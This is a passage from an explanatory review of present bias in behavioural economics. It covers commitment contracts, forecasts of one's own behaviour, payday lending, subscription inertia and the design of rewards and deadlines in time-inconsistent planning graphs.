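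Another quarter of the sample could open an account like the one Ashraf and colleagues designed, which blocks withdrawals but does not require deposits. More people took it (42 percent), but it raised average savings by only 148 pesos, and 79 percent of them never made a second deposit. Because missing a deposit carries no penalty, a present-biased saver can keep putting it off.

Commitment devices often fail in other experiments too. John's review of the literature includes a study by Bai and co-authors (2018), who offered prepaid preventive doctor's visits for high blood pressure. About 14 percent of people bought them, and only 34 percent of the buyers attended even one visit. The buyers had treated the money they had already spent as a reason to go, but it is not a penalty, because the patient cannot recover it by attending. Prepaying only makes the visit free, which may not be enough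 to offset the trouble of going.

### Why so few people pay

Commitment is more popular when it is free. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), in *Working over Time*, asked participants to decide when to do unpleasant tasks and, separately, when to receive money. Participants showed very little time inconsistency about money but were present-biased about effort. Many wanted to commit to their earlier choices about effort, but demand fell sharply once commitment had even a small price. Bisin and Hyndman (2019), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, also found robust demand among students for self-imposed deadlines. Price reduced demand less in Schilbach's study of drinking in India, also in John's review, where 49 percent of people chose payments that depended on staying sober when the choice was free and 32 percent did when it cost them money.

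Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, noted that few commitment devices have reached the market without the involvement of behavioural economists or their students. He explained this with a model of a task that takes one hour. The value of the agent's time varies from day to day, and the agent learns each day's value only when that day comes. Each day of delay costs L. The agent can commit in advance to doing the task on the first day, or it can leave itself free to wait for a cheap day. If it stays free, it does the task once the hour costs no more than

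c* = β(L + V),

where V is the expected long-run cost of facing the same choice the next day.

Laibson sets β = 0.7, δ = 1, L = $5 and the average value of an hour at $20. Every value within the range is equally likely. The next table uses Laibson's equations to give the long-run cost that the agent expects under each arrangement.

| Value of the hour | Committed to the first day | Free, β̂ = 0.7 | Free, β̂ = 0.85 | Free, β̂ = 1 |
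|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $40 | $20.00 | $15.97 | $15.23 | $15.00 |
| $15 to $25 | $20.00 | $23.07 | $20.72 | $20.00 |

If the hour can cost from $0 to $40, even the sophisticated agent refuses to commit. Its procrastination costs it only 97 cents compared with ideal timing, while committing would remove the chance to wait for a cheap day. If the hour always costs between $15 and $25, waiting gains little. The sophisticated agent then expects to save $3.07 by committing, but the partially naive one expects to save only $0.72 and the naive one nothing. Laibson roughly estimates the price and hassle of setting up a contract at $5, which is enough to deter all three.

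The model therefore gives three reasons for low demand: uncertainty, the price of commitment, and naivety. Low demand does not show that people are time-consistent, or even that they are naive. But the numbers depend on the task, and Laibson found other reasonable values at which a sophisticated agent would accept a free commitment. A count of formal contracts would also miss the cheap commitments that people make by themselves, such as installing website blockers or removing a distracting app, which Laibson (2018) lists in lecture slides.

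A one-visit version of the gym problem gives a simple rule for when uncertainty outweighs bias. Let the effort of a visit be uniform between 0 and 1, and let b be the later benefit. Without commitment, the agent expects to go if the effort is below β̂b. A contract that forces it to go helps if the effort is between β̂b and b, and hurts if the effort is above b. Adding up the gains and losses, the agent wants the contract only if

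(1 − β̂)b ≥ 1 − b.

With β̂ = 0.8, the agent accepts the contract only if b is at least 0.83, so it refuses if a visit would be a mistake on more than about 17 percent of days. With b = 0.6, it would refuse the contract but would still pay more for a small reward per visit than it expected to earn from it. The reward makes the agent go more often without forcing it to go on days when a visit would be a mistake.

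### Commitment that leaves some freedom

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) looked for the best compromise between commitment and flexibility in saving. A person knows they will be tempted to overspend but will sometimes have a real need to spend. Only their later self will know how great the need is, and that self, if biased, can exaggerate it. According to John's summary, the best contract requires a minimum amount of saving in each period and lets the saver choose whether to save more.

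Suppose a person has 100 to divide between spending c and saving the rest, and values the result in the long run at

θ ln c + ln(100 − c),

where the need θ is equally likely to take any value from 1 to 2. The person would like to spend between 50 and 66.7, depending on the need. With β = 0.8, the later self would spend between 55.6 and 71.4. The best rule in their framework is to require saving of at least 37.5, which caps spending at 62.5. The later self can still respond to need as long as θ is below 4/3. Above that, the cap prevents the worst overspending, at the cost of being slightly too strict when the need is greatest.

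The fixed deposits in John's experiment are closer to this rule than an account that only blocks withdrawals, and they raised average savings almost three times as much. But the theory assumes that the saver cannot break the rule, whereas John's clients could break theirs by paying a small penalty.

### Contracts to exercise less

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, questioned whether the people who sign these contracts want commitment. They asked 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest to choose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they visited the gym a minimum number of times over the next four weeks. The second option can never pay more, so members who chose it appear to want commitment. Sixty-four percent chose it when the minimum was 8 visits, 49 percent when it was 12 and 32 percent when it was 16.

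They also offered $80 if the member visited fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 percent of people took these contracts. Nearly half of those who committed to at least a given number of visits also committed to fewer than that number, and people who took one kind of contract were more likely to take the other. Someone might want to exercise more or less, but no self-control problem would give a person reason to take both contracts.

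Carrera and colleagues suggest that some people misjudge what a commitment contract is worth to them, while others like saying yes to offers or feel pressure to. Even random mistakes inflate take-up if few people want the contract. Suppose 5 percent of people want it and each person has a 10 percent chance of choosing wrongly. Then 4.5 percent sign because they want it and 9.5 percent sign by mistake, for a total of 14 percent.

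Confusion between the two kinds of contract is an unlikely explanation. Members who expected to make more visits thought they were more likely to meet the "more" condition and less likely to meet the "fewer" condition. Excluding people who failed attention or comprehension checks, or chose an obviously worse option, reduced take-up of the "fewer" contracts only from 31 to 30 percent. Members who expected to exceed the "fewer" limit by several visits took those contracts almost as often as everyone else, so the take-up did not come only from people for whom the contracts made no difference.

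The researchers also measured awareness of bias by how much members would pay for a higher reward per visit. A time-consistent person who expects to make 8 visits should value an extra $1 per visit at about $8. Someone who would pay more must also value the extra visits that the money will induce. On average, members were willing to pay $1.78 to $3.00 to get themselves to make one more visit, depending on which incentives the calculation includes. This shows some awareness of their bias, although they still overestimated their attendance. But this measure barely predicted who took the contracts that committed them to more visits.

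Carrera and colleagues also showed a random half of the members their own past attendance. In later waves, they told this half that earlier participants had overestimated their future attendance by one visit a week. Receiving both pieces of information made members more realistic and raised what they would pay to change their behaviour, but it cut take-up of the "more" contracts by 8 percentage points. A member who expects to miss the target also expects to lose the $80, so greater self-awareness can reduce demand for commitment.

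The contracts did change behaviour. In one wave, some members received the 12-visit incentive whether or not they had wanted the contract. The incentive added 3.5 visits among those who had wanted the contract and 4.0 among those who had not. Thirty-five percent of the members who had wanted it missed the target. Using an estimated model of present bias, Carrera and colleagues calculate that the average person who took a contract lost between $8 and $19, depending on the target. Some lost the $80, and others put off their visits and crowded too many into the final days. Society gained slightly, because the forfeited money was available for other uses. Paying everyone a small amount per visit would have done much more good for the same increase in attendance.

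### What take-up can show

Carrera and colleagues do not claim that everyone who signed a contract did so by mistake. Just over half of those who took a "more" contract refused the matching "fewer" contract, and some of them may have wanted commitment. But even this group did not put a higher value on changing their behaviour. The researchers also caution that their findings may not apply to other kinds of contract or behaviour.

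The data entry experiment is the best reason to take that caution seriously. Random mistakes would not explain why workers with large payday effects chose targets more often, or why the difference grew with experience. Workers in the experiment chose repeatedly, could set a modest target, and soon saw the effect on their pay, whereas a gym member who commits once to 12 visits has to predict four weeks of behaviour without practice.

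The evidence on who signs commitment contracts is mixed. In the studies by Ashraf, Kaur and Augenblick and their co-authors, people who measured as more impatient had higher demand for commitment. Carrera and colleagues cite John's study and one by Sadoff and co-authors as finding the opposite. Theory allows either result, because awareness of their own bias makes people want help but also makes them expect to fail. This is a problem for researchers who infer people's bias from the contracts they choose. Bai and co-authors did so by assuming that people face no uncertainty and never sign by mistake. Of the 33 studies of commitment contracts that Carrera and colleagues reviewed, only 17 mentioned that something other than a wish for commitment might explain take-up.

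The measures of bias may also be at fault. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and found far greater present bias when the consequence of a choice was certain than when it was risky. Reddinger did not study demand for commitment. But many experiments randomly select which of a participant's choices will count, and if this understates present bias, it could also obscure the link between bias and take-up.

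People may also get commitment without asking for it. Kaur and colleagues point out that employers impose fixed hours, minimum output and bonuses for meeting targets, and profit from the extra effort. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, argues that even naive people may join organisations that restrict them, if they choose based on how well existing members have done. This choice does not require them to forecast their own behaviour, so we cannot tell from their membership whether they know they are biased.

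## How naive are people, and what does it cost them?

Naive and sophisticated people may sign the same commitment contract, so economists also look for naivety in people's forecasts. They ask people to predict a choice they will make on a later date, then compare the prediction with the actual choice.

### From a forecast to an estimate of β̂

Suppose a job pays 10 per task, the pay arrives later, and doing e tasks takes effort worth e²/2. With δ = 1, three numbers are enough to estimate β and β̂:

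- A week ahead, the worker says how many tasks they want to do on the day. Effort and pay both lie in the future, so β drops out and the answer is 10.
- The worker also forecasts how many tasks they will choose to do when the day comes. The answer is 10β̂.
- On the day, only the effort is immediate, so the worker does 10β tasks.

A worker who wants to do 10 tasks, forecasts 9 and does 8 has β̂ = 0.9 and β = 0.8. They foresee half of their bias, since (1 − β̂)/(1 − β) = 0.5.

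Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, asked 100 participants over seven weeks how many transcription tasks they would do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. Participants chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks when the work was immediate, and the estimated β was 0.83. (In the example above, an 11 percent cut would mean a β of 0.89. If the burden of effort grew faster, in proportion to e^2.6, the same cut would mean 0.83.) Their forecasts implied that they understood at most 24 percent of this bias, so β̂ was about 0.96 or higher, which by this measure makes them close to fully naive.

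Forecasts can also be wrong because of projection bias, the tendency to assume that one will feel later as one feels now. Augenblick and Rabin use it to explain why participants wanted 4 to 12 percent fewer tasks when they had just finished some than when they were about to start. *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance* (Acland and Levy, 2013) includes both present bias and projection bias in one model.

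### Why paying for accuracy can distort the answer

Researchers often pay for accurate forecasts so that people take the question seriously. But the payment also gives people a reason to make their forecast come true, so it can act as a commitment. Suppose the worker above has β = 0.8 and earns a bonus of 1, paid with the wages, for doing exactly the number of tasks they forecast.

| Worker | Forecast without bonus | Forecast with bonus | Tasks done with bonus |
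|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated (β̂ = 0.8) | 8 | 9.26 | 9.26 |
| Partially naive (β̂ = 0.9) | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Naive (β̂ = 1) | 10 | 10 | 8 |

The sophisticated worker gives the highest forecast they will actually meet with the bonus in place, and so looks less biased than they are. The partially naive worker wrongly expects the bonus to get them to 10, and so looks fully naive. A smaller bonus distorts the forecasts less. With a bonus of 0.1, the sophisticated worker forecasts 8.4.

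Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, note that Augenblick and Rabin proved a limit on this distortion for tasks like theirs, where people can adjust their effort finely and face no uncertainty. The limit does not carry over to a yes-or-no choice that also depends on luck, such as whether to take out another loan. Allcott and colleagues therefore did not pay borrowers for accurate forecasts. Payment would have given people who think they borrow too much a reason to understate their chance of borrowing, to motivate themselves to avoid it later.

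### Gym members

DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, compared what 7,752 members of three New England health clubs paid with how often they went. At two of the clubs, members could pay a monthly fee, usually about $80 without an employer's subsidy, or buy a ten-visit pass for $100. Members who paid a monthly fee of at least $70 went 4.4 times a month in their first half-year, so each visit cost them about $17 instead of $10. Four in five would have paid less with ten-visit passes. Over a whole membership, the average loss was $614 of the $1,423 paid.

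The monthly contract renewed automatically, and members were slow to cancel it. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of the membership, which costs about $185 at $80 a month. Monthly members also paid extra for the right to leave at any time, yet they were 17 percent more likely than annual members to stay beyond a year. The annual contract expired unless the member renewed it, and members who started on it lost nothing on average compared with buying passes.

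Other explanations fit some of these facts. A sophisticated member might choose a flat fee as a commitment, because it makes each visit free, but would not expect to pay for months of absence. A forgetful member would cancel late but would have no reason to choose the wrong contract at the start. Pressure from sales staff could explain both mistakes, but not why the members who paid the most per visit also took the longest to cancel. We would expect that pattern if some members are more naive than others, but these data cannot separate naivety about self-control from other kinds of overconfidence, such as expecting to have more free evenings.

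DellaVigna and Malmendier had little direct evidence of how often gym members expected to go. In a survey of 48 people at a shopping mall, gym users expected to go 9.5 times in the next month, while the club members in the data went 4.17 times. These were different people, so the gap could partly reflect who was at the mall.

In *Biased Memory and Perceptions of Self-Control*, Sial, Sydnor and Taubinsky (2024) compared gym members' forecasts of their attendance with their entry records, at the gym where Carrera and colleagues had offered contracts to exercise more and contracts to exercise less. Members overestimated their chance of going on a given day by 15 percentage points, or about four visits in four weeks. Nearly all of them had been members for at least eight weeks, so they had some experience to learn from.

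Their memories were part of the problem. Members had gone on 23 percent of days but thought they had gone on about 32 percent. Sial and colleagues estimate that members were at least 19 percentage points more likely to remember a day when they went than a day when they didn't. Suppose someone goes on 23 percent of days and remembers 60 percent of those days but only 40 percent of the others. Visits then make up 31 percent of the days they remember. If they take those days as typical, more experience will not correct the error, because they will remember the new days with the same bias.

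Members who overestimated their past attendance by more than the median were no more present-biased than the others, but they were more naive. They understood about a quarter of their bias, while the others understood about half. They would also pay only $0.97 to get themselves to make one more visit, compared with $2.53 for the others. This correlation does not show that bad memory causes naivety, because people who start out too optimistic may fill gaps in memory with visits that never happened.

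### People repaying debts

In *Sticking to Your Plan*, Kuchler and Pagel (2019) studied 516 users of ReadyForZero, a US website that helped people pay off credit cards. When they joined, users stated how much they planned to repay each month. They owed $13,808 on average, and they reduced their debt by only 25 to 30 cents for each dollar of reduction they had planned.

A missed plan is weaker evidence of naivety than a wrong forecast, because the plan may have been an aspiration. Kuchler and Pagel therefore measured naivety separately, from users' spending. They judged impatience by how much a user's spending on things like restaurant meals jumped after payday. In their model, only a sophisticated person acts more patiently when they have more money available. By this test, about half the users were sophisticated.

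The sophisticated users' plans predicted their repayments significantly better than the naive users' plans did. A fortnightly dinner that happened to fall on payday could explain the jump in spending but not this difference. The division of users into these halves still depends on the model, and everyone in the sample had sought help with debt, so we can't infer from it how many people in general are naive.

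Allcott and colleagues found much less naivety among people who took out payday loans, which are small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday. In early 2019 they surveyed customers at 41 shops in Indiana and kept 1,205 valid responses. On average, borrowers put their chance of taking another payday loan within eight weeks at 70 percent, and 74 percent of the control group did so.

To find out whether borrowers thought they were present-biased, the researchers used the same kind of test as Carrera and colleagues. They offered borrowers $100, paid later, for staying out of payday debt for eight weeks. A time-consistent, risk-neutral borrower who expects this offer to cut their chance of borrowing from 70 to 50 percent would value it at about $40. This is $100 times 40 percent, the average of their chances of staying out of debt with and without the offer. Actual borrowers valued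 the offer 30 percent more than a time-consistent, risk-neutral person would, even though they disliked risk.

From these answers, Allcott and colleagues estimate an average β̂ of 0.76 to 0.87 and an average β of 0.74 to 0.83. The borrowers were about as present-biased as Augenblick and Rabin's participants but far more aware of it. The payday figure in the next table comes from these estimates.

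| Group | Share of their bias that they foresee |
|---|---|
| Participants doing transcription tasks | At most 24% |
| Gym members who most overestimate past visits | About 25% |
| Other gym members | About 50% |
| Payday borrowers | Roughly 75% to over 90% |

### When experience helps

Experience may explain why the payday borrowers predicted their own borrowing so well. Those who had taken three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months, about a quarter of the sample, underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points. More experienced borrowers were right on average. Each new loan means another visit to the shop and another fee, which gives borrowers clearer feedback than people get from skipping the gym.

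This comparison is between different people at one point in time, so learning may not explain all of it. Frequent borrowers might find their behaviour easier to predict because it varies less. Borrowers could also learn to expect another loan without becoming less naive about their self-control, if they blame their borrowing on low wages.

The newcomers' mistake can still be expensive. Under Indiana's fee limits, the average loan of $373 cost about $53, so a borrower who underestimates the chance of taking another loan by 20 percentage points overlooks at least $11 in expected fees, and more if they renew several times. Allcott and colleagues cite an experiment by Bertrand and Morse in which first-time borrowers took out fewer loans after learning about the fees and how often people borrow again. Giving newcomers this information addresses their error without taking credit away from experienced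 borrowers.

### What this means for payday loan bans

Critics of payday lending argue that people borrow because they wrongly expect to get out of debt quickly. Before publishing, Allcott and colleagues asked 103 experts to predict their results. The average expert thought borrowers would underestimate their chance of borrowing again by 30 percentage points, and more than half favoured bans. The actual error was 4 points, which weakens the critics' argument for a ban.

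Allcott and colleagues also simulated the policies, judging welfare by long-run preferences. With loans capped at $500, borrowers got 89 to 96 percent of the benefit a time-consistent borrower would, so a ban lowered their welfare. Limits on repeat borrowing raised welfare in some versions of the model by getting people to repay sooner.

These results apply to a market that already had price caps and disclosure rules. Only 2,236 of the 13,191 people who borrowed at the shops on survey days agreed to take part, although the final sample resembled other borrowers in income and loan size. The model also leaves out biases other than present bias and wrong forecasts. The results therefore support a case against bans for borrowers like these, but not a case for deregulation.

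### What happens when a payment card expires

When a bank replaces an expired, lost or stolen card, the customer usually has to give each subscription service the new details. If the customer does nothing, the subscription ends instead of renewing. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used US card records to follow ten popular services and found that cancellations rose sharply in the month a card was replaced. Many customers had apparently been paying for subscriptions they no longer wanted.

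The researchers fitted two models to the data:

- Customers forget. In an average month, only 18 percent of them consider whether to cancel, so someone who no longer values the service keeps it for about five and a half months. On average, this raises the seller's revenue by 87 percent.
- Customers pay attention but find cancelling a burden. On average, this raises revenue by 120 percent.

The effect varied widely between services, from 14 percent to more than 200 percent in the first model. Einav and colleagues think inattention matters more, but they cannot confirm this with their data. Naive procrastination would also fit the data, because someone who keeps putting off even a small chore would look like someone who finds cancelling very burdensome. Researchers could separate these explanations by sending reminders, which would give new information to customers who forgot but not to those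 who are procrastinating. They could also ask customers when they expect to cancel.

Both models take the initial subscribers as given, so these results don't show whether customers foresaw their inertia. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, studied the decision to sign up by offering more than a million readers of a European newspaper contracts that either renewed or cancelled automatically. Automatic renewal benefited the newspaper in the short term, but it reduced take-up by 35 percent and total subscribers over 20 months by 23 percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that most readers anticipated their inertia.

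These readers may have foreseen their forgetfulness and not their present bias. Either kind of foresight would keep a reader from signing up, so the cause made no difference to the newspaper's sales. But their staying away does not protect the readers who did sign up, who may have been more naive.

A firm that loses 35 percent of its sign-ups needs 54 percent more revenue from each remaining customer to break even. The average gains that Einav and colleagues found are larger than this, but the smallest, 14 and 17 percent, are well below it. Automatic renewal may therefore be profitable for some firms and not others. This calculation is only a rough guide because it combines results from different products and countries. The theory predicts that firms profit from renewal whenever customers are slightly naive, and the calculation shows why that prediction is too strong for a market where many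 customers are sophisticated and a firm offers everyone the same contract.

### Rules on cancelling

The best remedy depends on why customers stay. Making cancellation easier helps customers who find it a burden, but those who forget need a reminder. Einav and colleagues estimate that requiring an active choice every six months would remove 45 percent of the extra revenue if customers stay through inattention, and 48 percent if they stay because of the effort of cancelling. They do not estimate how the requirement would affect prices or sign-ups.

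The US Federal Trade Commission adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule in October 2024 that would have required sellers to make cancelling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025, before its main provisions took effect. The 2010 Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act still requires online sellers to offer a simple way to stop recurring charges.

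From June 19, 2026, EU Directive 2023/2673 requires online sellers to provide a button or similar function for withdrawing from a contract. The button covers the cooling-off period, usually 14 days, so it does little for someone who loses interest after five months. Germany has gone further and required a cancellation button for many online subscriptions since July 2022, though it only helps customers who remember the subscription and get around to cancelling.

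### How large the losses are

In Heidhues and Kőszegi's 2010 loan model, a slightly naive borrower can lose as much as a fully naive one. Allcott and colleagues find that this no longer holds when repayment costs vary unpredictably, because a slightly naive borrower then mispredicts their own choice only when the cost falls within a narrow range. Using observed behaviour, they calculate that the losses from naivety are small.

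However, Indiana's lenders could not offer the contract in the 2010 model, because state law capped their charges and banned late fees. This left them little room to design a penalty around the borrower's mistake. The payday evidence therefore shows that the jump is not inevitable, but we cannot tell from it what lenders would do if they could write any contract.

Researchers cannot tell from timing data alone how naive or biased borrowers are. Heidhues and Strack, in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019), show that a time-consistent person facing different unobserved shocks could produce the same pattern of delays as a present-biased person. Someone might renew a loan several times because they are waiting to receive a large payment, and default if it never comes. An estimate of β from delays in repaying a loan or cancelling a subscription therefore depends on what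 the researcher assumes about those shocks.

Naivety can also be costly to society when competition returns the profits to customers. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2015), in *On the Welfare Costs of Naiveté in the US Credit-Card Market*, assume that naive cardholders ignore some charges when they choose a card. Competing banks use the revenue from those charges to lower the price that customers notice, so some people take cards that are worth less to them than they cost to provide. For a competitive market with a straight demand curve, the loss is

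½ × elasticity × (share of cost overlooked)² × revenue.

The elasticity measures how strongly demand responds to the price that customers expect. In 2009, card issuers earned about $932 from each household with a card. With an elasticity of 1, the loss per household was half of that, $466, if customers expected cards to be free, and $214 if they expected to pay $300 a year. An elasticity of ½ would halve both losses, and Heidhues and Kőszegi knew of no empirical estimate of the elasticity. The assumptions behind the $466 figure also imply that banning credit cards would be efficient, which is a reason to treat the figure as an illustration.

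Because the formula squares the share of the cost that customers overlook, the loss falls quickly as they become more realistic. If cardholders overlooked only a quarter of what they paid, the formula would give a loss of $29 per household. Experienced payday borrowers may be that realistic. Kuchler and Pagel's users fell much further short of their repayment plans, but nobody asked them how much interest they expected to pay.

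## Where should rewards be placed along a long task?

Most of the choices so far concerned a single loan, purchase or job. A degree or a large project takes many steps, and a present-biased agent reconsiders its plan at each one. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) models any task of this kind. Researchers can use the model to work out how badly a biased agent can do in the worst case and how a principal could redesign the task.

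### Tasks as graphs

In the model, a task is a network of nodes joined by one-way steps, with no way back to an earlier node. Each node is a state of progress, and each step has a cost. At each node the agent looks at every route to the goal and picks the one that minimises

cost of the next step + β × (total cost of all later steps).

The agent takes one step and then recalculates. It is naive because it assumes that it will follow the rest of its planned route. The discount factor δ is 1. If there is a reward r at the goal, the agent continues only while the perceived cost of the remaining route is at most βr. It discounts the reward even when the goal is one step away.

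Dementiev, Fomin and Ignatiev (2021), in *Inconsistent Planning*, describe a researcher who has to write some reviews by Friday. Writing them takes 6 hours, and each day of delay wastes, say, 2.5 hours on distractions. With β = 1/2, writing on Monday counts as 6 hours, while waiting until Tuesday counts as 2.5 + ½(6) = 5.5. The naive researcher waits, repeats the calculation every day, and writes the reviews on Friday, having spent 16 hours instead of 6. A sophisticated researcher works backwards from Friday, sees that waiting on Monday would delay the reviews until Wednesday, and writes them at once.

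In the original example, each delay wastes 3 hours, so the researcher is indifferent between writing and waiting every day. They may spend anywhere from 6 to 18 hours, depending on how they break the ties. Dementiev and colleagues show that in larger graphs the total effort of the possible routes can differ exponentially, so they let the agent choose at random between tied options.

An agent may also abandon a half-finished task. Suppose a task has two steps, costing 1 and 4, and a reward of 7. At the start, the naive agent compares 1 + ½(4) = 3 with ½(7) = 3.5 and begins. After the first step it compares 4 with 3.5 and quits. A sophisticated agent would foresee this and never start. A reward of 8 would get either agent to finish.

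### How bad can it get?

The cost ratio is the agent's total cost divided by the cost of the lowest-cost route. For a naive agent it can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose that waiting is free but the cost of finishing starts at 1 and rises by 90 percent a day. With β = 1/2, finishing tomorrow always seems to cost 0.95 times as much as finishing today, so the agent waits as long as it can. After ten days the cost is 1.9¹⁰, or about 613. A weak bias can also produce a high ratio. At β = 0.9, the agent still waits when the cost rises by 10 percent a day, and after 50 days the cost reaches 117.

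One step can multiply the agent's remaining cost by at most 1/β, because the agent moves to a new node only if β times the remaining cost from there is no more than the full remaining cost from where it stands.

Kleinberg and Oren prove that any graph with an exponentially large cost ratio contains a large "fan", a chain of nodes each with its own route to the same end point, as in the waiting example. *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (Tang, Teng and colleagues, 2014) gives a precise bound. If a graph contains no fan with k nodes in its chain, the ratio is at most (1/β)ᵏ⁻². With β = 1/2 and no fan of four nodes, for example, the agent's cost is at most four times the minimum.

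For a sophisticated agent the ratio never exceeds 1/β, however large the graph. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, prove this by working backwards from the goal:

- Suppose the bound holds at every later node, and multiply all perceived costs by 1/β, so that the agent inflates the next step and counts later steps at their true cost.
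- The agent could take the first step of the cheapest route. That step counts for 1/β times its cost, and by assumption the agent's later selves would spend at most 1/β times the minimum from there. This option therefore looks no worse than 1/β times the cheapest route.
- The agent chooses something that looks at least as good, and its true cost is no higher than its perceived cost.

The naive agent compares routes the same way, but its forecast of later costs is wrong, so the last step of the proof fails.

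An agent that underestimates its bias even slightly can lose this protection. If β = 0.5, β̂ = 0.51, and the cost of finishing rises by 98 percent a day, the agent waits each day because it believes it will finish tomorrow. After ten days, the cost is 926 times what it was at the start. An agent that overestimates its bias has a ratio of at most 1/β̂.

The bounds swap places when the agent collects rewards instead of paying costs, as with the film coupon in the first section.

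| Agent | Costs: worst ratio of cost paid to minimum | Rewards: worst ratio of maximum to reward collected |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Exponential in the number of steps | 1/β |
| Sophisticated | 1/β | Exponential in the number of steps |

These are worst cases over all graphs, and many real tasks have more structure. *Present-Biased Optimization* (Fomin, Fraigniaud and Golovach, 2021) studies tasks such as choosing books that together cover a list of topics, where the agent always reads the easiest book in its plan first. For a naive agent that takes k steps, the ratio is at most k. Putting off a book doesn't make it harder to read, which removes the main source of the exponential loss.

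### Deadlines and smaller parts

A principal can help a naive agent by removing options. In Kleinberg and Oren's example, a student has three weeks to complete two projects. A week costs the student 1 with no project, 4 with one and 9 with both. The reward for passing is 16, and β = 1/2. The student does nothing in the first two weeks, and by the second week plans to do both projects in the third. In week three, the cost of 9 exceeds the discounted reward of ½(16) = 8, so the student drops the course. If the first project is due by the end of week two, the student does one project in each of the last two weeks and passes.

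The deadline also reduces the reward needed, from 18 to 12, for the student to finish the course. Unlike the employer in the earlier deadline example, the instructor knows exactly how hard the work is.

Splitting the work can have a similar effect. If the researcher can write half of the reviews in 3 hours on one day and the rest in 3 hours the next, starting on Monday counts as 3 + ½(3) = 4.5, which is less than the 5.5 for waiting. On Tuesday, finishing takes 3 hours and waiting counts as 4, so the researcher finishes. *Chunking Tasks for Present-Biased Agents* (2023) studies how to split steps across a whole graph so that agents take the route with the least total effort.

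The parts should usually not be equal. Kleinberg and Oren consider a task of cost c and reward r for a population whose β is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With the best split into k parts, the share of people who finish is

(1 − c/r)^(1/k).

If a task takes 75 units of effort and the reward is worth 100, only 25 percent of people finish it in one piece. Splitting it into two equal parts raises that to 40 percent, and the best two-part split, 25 and then 50, raises it to 50 percent. The first part has to be smaller because the person still has the second ahead of them. At the start they weigh 25 against β(100 − 50), and later they weigh 50 against β(100). Both steps require a β of at least 0.5, so nobody starts and then quits. With the best split into four parts, 71 percent finish. These figures assume that splitting the task adds no effort.

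### Paying at milestones

An intermediate reward can sometimes replace a deadline. The instructor could leave the student free to postpone, but give a reward of 2 for finishing the first project by the end of week two and 10 for passing the course. These rewards, which again total 12, are just enough to get the student through. If the full 12 came at the end, the student would postpone both projects and drop out. The intermediate reward works because the student loses it by waiting.

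Rewards cannot always do this. In *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents*, Albers and Kraft (2016) describe Alice, who earns 1 euro for washing the family car. The job costs her i/50 on day i, waiting is free, and β = 1/3. Each day she prefers to do the job tomorrow, and on day 50 she gives up. A deadline on day 16 solves the problem, since the job then costs her 0.32 and she values the reward at 0.33. A larger reward only makes her wait until the last possible day. If that is day 100, the family has to pay 6 euros, compared with 6 cents if the deadline is day 1. The reward fails because it is the same whichever day she does the job.

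Kleinberg and colleagues show that, for sophisticated agents, moving rewards to intermediate steps never requires less total reward than removing options, and in some graphs it requires almost twice as much.

### Rewards that nobody collects

A naive agent may work for a reward that it never receives. In another of Albers and Kraft's examples, washing the car takes Alice 1 unit of effort and cleaning her room takes 6. She receives a reward of 10 if she does both. With β = 1/3, the plan is worth −1 + ⅓(10 − 6) = ⅓ to her, so she washes the car. When it is time to clean the room, the effort of 6 is immediate and the discounted reward is worth only 3.33 to her, so she stops. The family gets a clean car without paying her the 3 they would have had to offer for washing it alone.

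The distant reward works like the baseline option in an exploitative contract. A sophisticated Alice would foresee that she wouldn't clean the room, so washing the car would take 1 unit of effort and earn her nothing. A partially naive Alice would fall for the offer if β̂ is at least 0.6. If the family promised 17.9 instead of 10, the offer would work at almost any β̂ above 1/3.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that unused options never help to motivate a sophisticated agent. If it follows a route when other options are available, it would also follow that route without them, because it never counted on them. Kleinberg and Oren had found graphs in which a naive agent reaches the goal only because it first plans a different route. They point out that this need not involve deceit. For example, someone may take up the violin hoping to become a concert soloist, then settle for playing as a hobby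 and be glad they started.

Larger rewards can also backfire with a sophisticated agent. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, a task has two steps that cost 3 each, but halfway through the agent can postpone the second step, which raises its cost to 5. With β = 1/2, the outcomes are:

| Reward | Naive agent | Sophisticated agent |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Starts, postpones, quits | Finishes without delay, at a cost of 6 |
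| 10 | Postpones, finishes at a cost of 8 | Does not start |
| 11 | Postpones, finishes at a cost of 8 | Postpones, finishes at a cost of 8 |

At a reward of 9, the sophisticated agent knows it would quit if it postponed, so it doesn't postpone. At 10, it would postpone and then finish, which makes the whole task look like too much effort from the start. Removing the option to postpone would get both agents to finish for a reward of 9.

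### Why the best design is hard to find

Checking a design for a naive agent is easy, since a computer can simulate the agent step by step. Finding the best design is much harder because the designer can't optimize each node separately. Removing an option may stop the agent from straying at one node but also remove the plan that would have led it to that node.

Albers and Kraft prove that, for a fixed reward, it is NP-complete to decide whether removing some steps would get the agent to the goal. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no fast algorithm can solve every case, or always come within a factor of √n/4 of the smallest sufficient reward, where n is the number of nodes. Their own algorithm comes within a factor of 1 + √n, which is 11 for a graph of 100 nodes. If β is small, it keeps only the route whose hardest step takes the least effort. Otherwise, it keeps only the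 route that takes the least total effort.

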